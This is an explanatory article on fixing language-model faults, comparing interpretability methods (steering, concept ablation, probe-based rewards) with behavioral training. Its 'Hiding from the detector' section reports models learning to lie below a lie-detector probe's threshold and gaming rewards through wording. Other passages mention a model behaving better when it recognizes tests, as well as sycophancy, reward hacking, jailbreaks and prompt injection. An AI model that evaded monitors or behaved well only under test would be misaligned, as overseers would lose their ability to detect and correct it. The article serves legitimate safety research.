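The complaint about behavioral training is that a reward or an example carries little information about what was wrong inside the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 conversations in which a user insists on something false and the right reply is to disagree. The model could learn to stick to the facts or to contradict anyone who insists. Both habits fit all 500 examples and differ only when the user is right. Mark Bissell, an engineer at Goodfire, hopes that access to a model's internals will let developers control which of these lessons it learns. For faults already in a model, he proposes "surgical edits", such as removing a bias toward the Chinese government's views from some Chinese models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem Bissell describes is real.

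Orgad and colleagues add that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may cause new problems. They also argue that ordinary tests can detect a failure without revealing its cause. An engineer who knows the cause can predict which other inputs will fail and check whether they do. Transluce's repair of decimal comparisons shows the practical appeal of an internal fix, since it needed no training and an engineer could undo it by switching the neurons back on.

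Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers who can't see inside a model can't rule out dangerous tendencies such as deception. He compared interpretability to a medical scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease before prescribing a drug, then repeats to see whether the drug is working. In that comparison, the drug can still be training, so his argument supports inspecting a model's internals more strongly than it supports changing them directly.

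### The case for behavioral training

Behavioral training can fix a fault that nobody has located, because gradient descent adjusts whichever weights improve the answers. This matters most when a behavior depends on many parts of the network, as Phi's sign errors did. Training could adjust all the layers involved at once, including any that nobody had noticed.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are complex systems whose behavior is unlikely to reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to follow. This is a good reason to doubt repairs that depend on such an explanation, but not a reason to leave the internals alone. Hendrycks helped develop RMU and circuit breakers, and he and Hiscott favor studying and controlling a model's representations as a whole.

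Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported in 2025 that probes using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple probes on the raw activations at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The tests used kinds of data that the probes had not seen. The team had high hopes for SAEs but gave research on them a lower priority after these results. According to the notes for the Latent Space episode, Goodfire has also found that classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. These results weaken the claim that SAEs give engineers a cleaner set of parts to work with, but they concern detection, so they don't show that editing a feature would fail.

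Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, and his colleagues later argued that researchers should choose a practical task, measure progress on it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Nanda did not conclude that researchers should stop looking inside models. Orgad and colleagues likewise want interpretability methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning on the same task, so an appealing explanation alone would not count in a method's favor.

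### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering in AxBench. They gave 144 examples for each concept to the methods that needed data. Half of the examples expressed the concept, and the fine-tuning methods used only that half. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from a description of the concept.

The table gives steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over the two layers tested in each Gemma 2 model. The last column gives each method's AUC for detecting the concept in text.

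| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

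Prompting improved greatly in the larger model, but steering with a difference of averages or an SAE feature did not. If that pattern continues in still larger models, prompting will become harder to beat.

Changing activations did better in these results than it first appears. LoReFT, which had the best average of the fine-tuning methods, learns an edit to the model's activations and leaves the weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, steers by adding a single vector, as the difference of averages does, but scores more than twice as high. It learns its vector by training the model to produce the example answers while also learning to detect the concept. Another method that learned a vector from example answers scored only 0.026, so training on answers wasn't enough by itself. Still, a developer can get a useful edit to activations by optimizing it for the result, without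 first working out what the activations mean.

As with the hallucination probes, a method that detected a concept well did not necessarily control it well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

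In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen brought the score of SAE features close to LoRA's, but the two scores aren't quite comparable. They tested the features on Stack Exchange tags, but instead of training LoRA on those tags, they used its score on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, possibly because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

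The better labels seem to have mattered. Easier tags probably don't explain the whole gain, because the features also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for whether the concept appeared in the answer. The choice of steering strength isn't an obvious explanation either. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

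Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for production. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful to researchers checking whether a feature's label is right.

### Ten faults and 1,601 attempted repairs

AxBench tests methods on concepts such as baseball, not on faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose how to fix ten real faults. These included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it is processing. The main experiments used small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

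For each fault, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a program to retrain the model, and ran it for about 30 minutes on one high-end processor. After seeing the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, the agent tried again. It could use any kind of intervention, including activation steering, but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

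On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a score rises from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this percentage across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A program rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

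For every fault, the top method on the leaderboard also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers, because the humans had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

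These repairs were often far from complete. Chen and colleagues also had one language model hold difficult conversations with the repaired models while a judge rated the worst behavior from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but for deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

### Which methods the agents used

Most of the agents' methods were behavioral training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the main technique in 56% of the 1,601 methods. Another 28% used preference optimization, which makes the better of two answers more probable. Activation steering appeared in 24%, always as an addition to another training method. For jailbreaks, the agents often combined fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

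The winning method for sycophancy also worked partly on the model's internals. It steered a copy of the model away from a direction associated with agreeing with users, then trained the original to match the steered copy's next-token probabilities. After training, the original's weights reproduced the effect of the steering, so it no longer had to be applied.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some techniques forbidden. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even though the agents could build any training data the rules allowed. Allowing them to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction on technique, they reached 26.4%, and 74% of the methods in that run used steering. Steering may therefore account for much of the last 7.7 points, but each condition was run only once, and the unrestricted agents could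 also use other techniques.

The rules of the experiment probably favored training. Each agent had to submit weights, which would have made it hard to use run-time fixes that check the activations on every request, such as capping or conditional steering. The agents also tended to choose whichever method dominated the literature on a given fault. Their choices are good evidence that training can reduce many faults, but they are not a fair comparison of training and run-time fixes.

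In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had an agent repair safety faults by fine-tuning alone. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Political bias is Bissell's example of a fault that needs a surgical edit, so a company that wants to sell such edits should compare them with an automated fine-tuning agent.

### What training cost, and what it missed

The agents' results also weaken two common arguments for internal fixes, that they need less data and less time. The typical training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and larger sets generally didn't lead to better scores. Lee and colleagues needed 100 instructions for their refusal vector, so the difference in data can be modest. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best of those ideas after an average of 6.4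 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the processors.

The side effects support the other camp. IFEval scores fell after the repairs for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The repair for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, also lowered its GSM8K score by 10 points. Anthropic's summary says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", and the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says the chosen methods preserve general ability. The paper says "largely preserves", which fits the data better.

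Any single IFEval drop could be chance, because the test had only 200 prompts and the program could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. But scores dropped after all ten repairs, which is hard to explain by chance, even though several repairs share a starting model and so are not independent tests.

Training also fits the model to whatever the developer measures. When a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods improved the score on that benchmark but left the average score on unseen ones almost unchanged. A developer who checks a behavioral repair only on the benchmark used to develop it could easily miss this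 failure to generalize.

The easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The best acceptable repair scored 21.61 out of 100. Another scored 48.02, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 repairs they rejected, 69 had this problem. Steering along a refusal direction can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

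### What laboratories do with their own models

Published accounts mostly show laboratories using internal methods to diagnose faults and training to correct them. Orgad and colleagues write that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and choosing training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's descriptions of the model's activations helped researchers find faulty training examples. In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed representations associated with recognizing a test. The model then sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested. Anthropic used this intervention for evaluation and did not present it as a repair to the released model.

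The study of automated researchers included a trial closer to a laboratory's normal work. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best repair, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues allowed Sonnet 5 to create training data but not to invent new methods, so the trial can't show whether an internal fix would have done better. Sonnet 5 had also optimized its repairs against this kind of audit, while the released model's training had to serve many purposes that the audit didn't measure.

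Some companies use internal signals in finished products. Goodfire's probes help the Japanese company Rakuten find personal data in English and Japanese text before it reaches outside providers. Rakuten couldn't let Goodfire train on real customers' data, so Goodfire trained the probes on artificial examples. The probes add very little delay and don't need a second large model, but they only detect private text and don't change the language model. Goodfire has also steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, to write in Gen-Z slang while still using its tools correctly. This shows that steering can change a very large model's style, but correcting a fault would be a harder test.

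When a fault is urgent, a developer may be able to restore an earlier version of the model instead of using an internal fix or behavioral training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and restored an earlier version within days. Restoring the old weights removes the fault completely if the earlier version lacked it, and is practical if nobody urgently needs the new version's improvements.

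These examples suggest that laboratories do not yet routinely correct released models by editing their internals. Some may have done so without reporting it, since companies publish only part of what they do.

### A decision guide

A clear instruction in the prompt takes the least effort to try, and AxBench gives a good reason to try it first. If it fails, the choice depends on what the developer can measure, which parts of the system they control, and how soon they need a fix. The table gives a starting point for each case. Whichever method an engineer tries, they should test the alternative on the same cases.

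| Situation | Route to try first | Reason and main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer can use the model only through a company's interface | Prompting, then any fine-tuning the company offers | An internal fix requires access to activations or weights. |
| A recent update caused the fault | Return to the previous version | This is fast and well understood, but it also removes the update's improvements. |
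| The fault is urgent, and a detector can recognize the affected requests | A run-time fix that acts only when the detector fires | The operator can remove it later. False alarms and missed cases need testing before release. |
| The behavior is broad, such as sycophancy, and several good tests exist | Behavioral training | Training can change many parts of the model together. A single benchmark is not enough, and harmless requests need their own test. |
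| Prompting has failed, and a narrow property should not affect the answer, such as race in hiring | An internal fix, limited to the relevant service | Karvonen and Marks reduced bias this way where prompts had failed. Other tasks may need the same information. |
| The fault appears in many layers, or the wrong answer has a large lead | Behavioral training | A small edit is unlikely to be enough, as Phi's sign errors showed. |
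| The developer will publish the weights | A change stored in the weights | Users can leave out a run-time step. They can also retrain the model, so the developer should test whether the fault returns. |
| The model may behave well only when it recognizes a test | Internal diagnosis before any repair | Training on test results could teach the model to recognize tests better. A probe's reading still needs causal evidence. |
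| Neither the cause nor a reliable test is known | No repair yet; collect failures and build a test | Without a test, an engineer can't tell whether either route has worked. |

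## Using interpretability to guide training

Three methods use a model's internals to influence which behavior it learns when several fit the training examples equally well. Concept ablation and preventative steering change the model's activations only during training. The third method, features as rewards, uses internal detectors to score the model's attempts to correct its own errors. Circuit breakers and CRISP also train on activations, but they are meant to remove something the model already knows or does.

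### Removing a concept while the model trains

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, and in the training set every nurse is a woman and every professor a man. A rule based on the job and a rule based on gender both score 100%, so the model may learn a mixture of the two.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, deal with this by finding SAE features for the unwanted concept and ablating them throughout fine-tuning. The finished model runs without the ablation.

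A toy model shows why the effect can last. Let its score be

s = a·o + b·g

where o is 1 if the biography describes a nurse's work and −1 if it describes a professor's, and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A positive score means "nurse". Both weights start at 0, and training stops when every example scores 2 in the right direction. Since o and g always match in the training set, a and b receive the same updates and both end at 1. A male nurse then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the model can only guess. If the ablation holds g at 0 during training, b never changes and a rises to 2. The information about gender returns when the developer removes the ablation, but the score no longer depends on it, and the male nurse scores 2.

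The calculation also shows two ways the ablation can fail. If another feature carries the same information, perhaps one for first names, the model can learn to use that feature instead. If b was already large before fine-tuning, the ablation does nothing to reduce it.

Casademunt and colleagues report that ablation completely eliminated the unwanted correlation in a gender-bias task. In a harder task, where the model had to learn to answer the intended multiple-choice questions and ignore others, ablation worked in 12 of 16 cases. Another workshop version, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports success in 13 of 17 cases across both tasks, which is the same result if the gender task counts as one more case. It also reports that ablating random features worked significantly worse.

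*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of a related method. The researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, while blocking either features related to artifacts in the data or an equal number of features related to mortality. Predictions improved in the first case and got worse in the second, so the effect depended on which concept was blocked, not just on the disturbance to training.

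Ablation during training may also succeed where ablation at run time fails. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model still produced what its training data had warned against 88% of the time when four associated features were set to zero at run time. Fine-tuning with those features at zero brought the rate to 0%, with a modest loss in coding ability. This is weak evidence from a single-author study. The fine-tuned model also had extra training, so isolating the effect of ablation requires a comparison with a model given the same training without ablation.

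Sometimes the task needs the concept. A medical model may need a patient's sex for some diagnoses even if it shouldn't use it for others, and a model that trains without the concept can't learn the difference. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes acting on the weight gradients instead, so that the model keeps the concept but doesn't learn the spurious correlation. The method finds the direction from the weight changes, so nobody has to label the concept first.

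### Adding the trait that nobody wants

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question, an effect they call emergent misalignment. One possible defense is to ablate the responsible concepts. Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it "seems to somewhat work". He expects methods that use internals in training to be most effective for problems like this one, where the aim is to shape what a model generalizes from its data.

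In 2025, Anthropic's work on persona vectors introduced preventative steering, a counterintuitive defense in which researchers add a persona vector at strength α during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as "evil". It is the difference between the model's average activations when answering under a prompt that brings out the trait and under one that brings out its opposite.

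Suppose the model's reading along the trait starts at 0, and the training examples would be easiest to fit at a reading of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If the developer instead adds a vector that supplies the 5 (α = 5), fitting the examples no longer requires the weights to change along this trait, and the reading goes back to 0 when the developer removes the vector. With α = 3, the weights would still learn the remaining 2, and with α = 8 they would learn −3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same explanation, that the added vector means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction.

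Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested the method independently on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without an evil vector at α = 5. The table shows the percentage of its answers that a judge rated misaligned but coherent.

| Training data | General questions, no defense | General questions, steering | Trained subject, no defense | Trained subject, steering |
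|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Misalignment on general questions fell by an average of 96.6%, and the answers were also more coherent. The test used only eight general questions, each in three formats, and each score comes from one run, but the effect is large in all four rows. On three of the four subjects, steering also blocked much of the narrow behavior being trained (right-hand columns). That does no harm when the behavior is giving bad legal advice, but a customer who wanted an odd but harmless habit might find that the model had hardly learned it.

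Steering did little harm to general learning in supervised training. The steered model did about as well as a normally fine-tuned one on algebra problems with swapped operator meanings, and better on reading questions in Faroese (48.8% versus 41.6%).

The method worked badly with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Without the evil vector, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on school math problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector, the score ended at 66.0% at α = 1 and 38.3% at α = 5, probably because the model had to write its answers with the vector in place, so few earned a reward. Supervised training avoids this problem by supplying the answers.

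An operator could instead fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Kaczér and colleagues report that their best defenses reduced broad misalignment by about 95%, and they mention earlier work in which steering SAE features after training reduced it by around 85%, but the models were different. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares both uses of the same vector at the same layer. However, it tests MMLU and resistance to attacks only for preventative steering, and it applies run-time steering to the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. It therefore can't establish which method reduces general ability less when both have to deal with the same bad training data. The clearer advantage of preventative steering is that it requires no extra step on each request.

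Changing only the training data worked almost as well as steering. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary examples, choosing those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94.3% and let the model learn the narrow lesson in all four subjects, although its answers were less coherent than with steering. They consider it the best defense overall. A developer who can find such examples may not need to change the model's activations.

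Inoculation prompting, a related method that needs no vector, tells the model to be evil in the system prompt during training, then removes the instruction. It didn't interfere with learning math, but it protected the 7B model much less well than steering did. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) warns that the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. That would be a serious gap in the protection, and it seems worth testing for after preventative steering too.

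### Rewarding corrections with internal detectors

In February 2026, researchers at Goodfire used internal detectors to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use "features" for information that probes can read from activations, not for entries in an SAE's dictionary. Checking every claim in a long answer with a capable model and a web search is expensive. They did this for a limited set of answers, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained probes to predict its verdicts. Training then proceeded as follows:

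1. The model writes a long answer. One probe marks each factual claim, and another estimates the chance that it is false.
2. When that estimate is high enough, the system asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A reward probe scores the response. There is one for retractions and one for corrections, because a correction also has to supply the right fact. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
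4. The system multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable.

If the probe gives a correction a score of 0.8 and the two ratings are 1 and 0.5, the reward is their product, 0.4. Multiplying prevents the model from getting a high reward for a correction that scores highly on the probe but is unreadable.

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the whole system. The trained model by itself hallucinated 10% less, which is the reduction an operator would get by publishing only the trained weights. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it contributed another 35 points, apparently by making the rest of the answer more careful, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The system also generated 32 candidates for each correction and used the probes to choose among them. The original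 model, with the detectors and inserted corrections but no training, hallucinated about 31% less.

The detectors caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so it dealt properly with about a third of all its hallucinations. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

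Prasad and colleagues looked for side effects more widely than most. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point. The tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, which is probably a real loss if they used the full test of about 14,000 questions. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it wasn't hallucinating less just by saying less. With inserted corrections it made 59.1, so a small part of the 58% reduction could come from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time. Repeated corrections occasionally made an answer degenerate.

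### Hiding from the detector

Suppose a detector reads the first coordinate of a model's activation, which is (3, 0) when the model is about to lie. A developer adds a training penalty for high readings. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model honest, but it could also move the activation to (0, 3) and adjust later layers to read the second coordinate. The model would then tell the same lie with a detector reading of zero.

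In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to training on interpretability signals, writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz has called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers need the same signals to find out when a model is misbehaving. If penalizing those signals teaches the model to conceal its misbehavior, developers lose their warning while the misbehavior continues.

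Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts this argument for the straightforward training of language models. He thinks it might not apply to a design in which the internal signal changes only the part of the system that holds its desires, and not the part the detector reads. He later corrected this, adding that if the system happens to find a deception that avoids the detector, the reward will still make that deception more common, even though no gradient passes through the detector.

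Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, produced this kind of evasion in an experiment. They used 65,000 examples in which a chat model could answer truthfully or contradict information it had been given. They scored a truthful answer 1, a lie that a probe detected −1, and a lie the probe missed 2. This scoring imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

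If the probe catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns

−p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

If a probe catches 57% of lies (p = 0.57), the expected reward for a lie is 0.29, much less than the 1 for telling the truth. A model that can't predict which lies the probe will miss should therefore learn honesty. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning with such a probe, the model learned which lies would escape, and 93% of its answers were lies, almost all of them below the probe's threshold. When they used a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies.

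Penalizing the model for drifting from its original output probabilities also kept it more honest when the probe was mediocre. Training on fixed pairs of answers, so that the model couldn't experiment with its own, kept lies below 25% at realistic detection rates. The data were synthetic and the rewards explicitly favored undetected lies, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other settings.

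In *Features as Rewards*, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model during training. This prevents the simplest way of gaming the reward, in which the trained model rearranges its own activations. The model can still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy, and Llama gamed its reward through wording. With a weak penalty on change, many of its answers began with the same vague phrase about initial reports.

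Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. Gemini, not the probes, measured the final hallucination rate, so a model that had only learned to score well on the probes shouldn't have improved. The reward probes also chose corrections equally well when they read the trained model's own activations. Both results are reassuring, but Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both training and test. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the outcome.

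### When evasion pays

Features as rewards is the most vulnerable of these methods to gaming, because a response that fools the probe gets as much reward as one that deserves its score. Concept ablation has no score to raise, but training can still work around it. Nanda argues that training follows the easiest path. If the job description predicts the answer as well as gender does, the ablation only has to make gender harder to use. If only the removed concept fits the data, the pressure to rebuild it elsewhere is much stronger. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* similarly says that removing a concept's direction from the gradients eventually fails when the data require the concept.

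Preventative steering removes the training pressure toward a trait rather than resisting it, because the vector already supplies what the model would otherwise learn from the examples. This probably makes it the method least exposed to that pressure, at least in supervised training. But if the vector captures only part of the trait, training can still teach the model the rest.

The main safeguard is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend this along with a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, strong limits on how much training can change the model, and training on fixed answers. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and slower, more expressive ones for the final audit. It concedes that interpretability tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that defeats one could defeat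 several.

Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps than about using a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Repeatedly retraining the probe would make the current method work better, but it might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. One commenter on his post doubted that reinforcement learning is safer than sending gradients through the probe, because reinforcement learning might teach the model a more general kind of concealment.

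Another commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that a developer who trains on answers can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to check. Nanda replied that activations can support many different detectors, and that breaking one needn't break the rest. He also doubts that current detectors are reliable enough to serve as the final test. Training new probes on models trained with each method would help settle this empirical dispute.

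### After the change has spread

An engineer can specify any of these interventions precisely, as a list of features, a vector and a strength, or a set of probes. But as with rerouting, the resulting weight changes have no comparably precise description. For instance, inoculating models against learning to write in Spanish also affected how much they learned to write in capital letters, and *Inoculation Prompting* gives no clear explanation for this.

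Some of the spread comes from fine-tuning itself. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks. The cosine similarity of the activations stayed above 0.960, but that of the SAE features computed from them fell as low as 0.557, with the largest changes in deeper layers. This can happen if most of an activation is a large component that hardly ever changes. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though their second and third coordinates are swapped.

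This can be a problem for concept ablation, which depends on features that researchers chose before training began. By the end of training, those features may no longer cover the concept. Probes on raw activations might stay reliable for longer, and the reward probes in *Features as Rewards* still worked on the trained model.

Prasad and colleagues also measured where their model's next-word probabilities had changed. The change was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, with large variation between runs, so the training affected supported claims nearly as much as unsupported ones.

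To measure the intervention's effect, a developer needs three models: the original, one fine-tuned normally, and one fine-tuned on the same data with the intervention. Comparing only the original and the last model would mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new data. The difference between the two fine-tuned models isolates the intervention's effect, and the tests for side effects and coverage apply to that difference as to any other repair.
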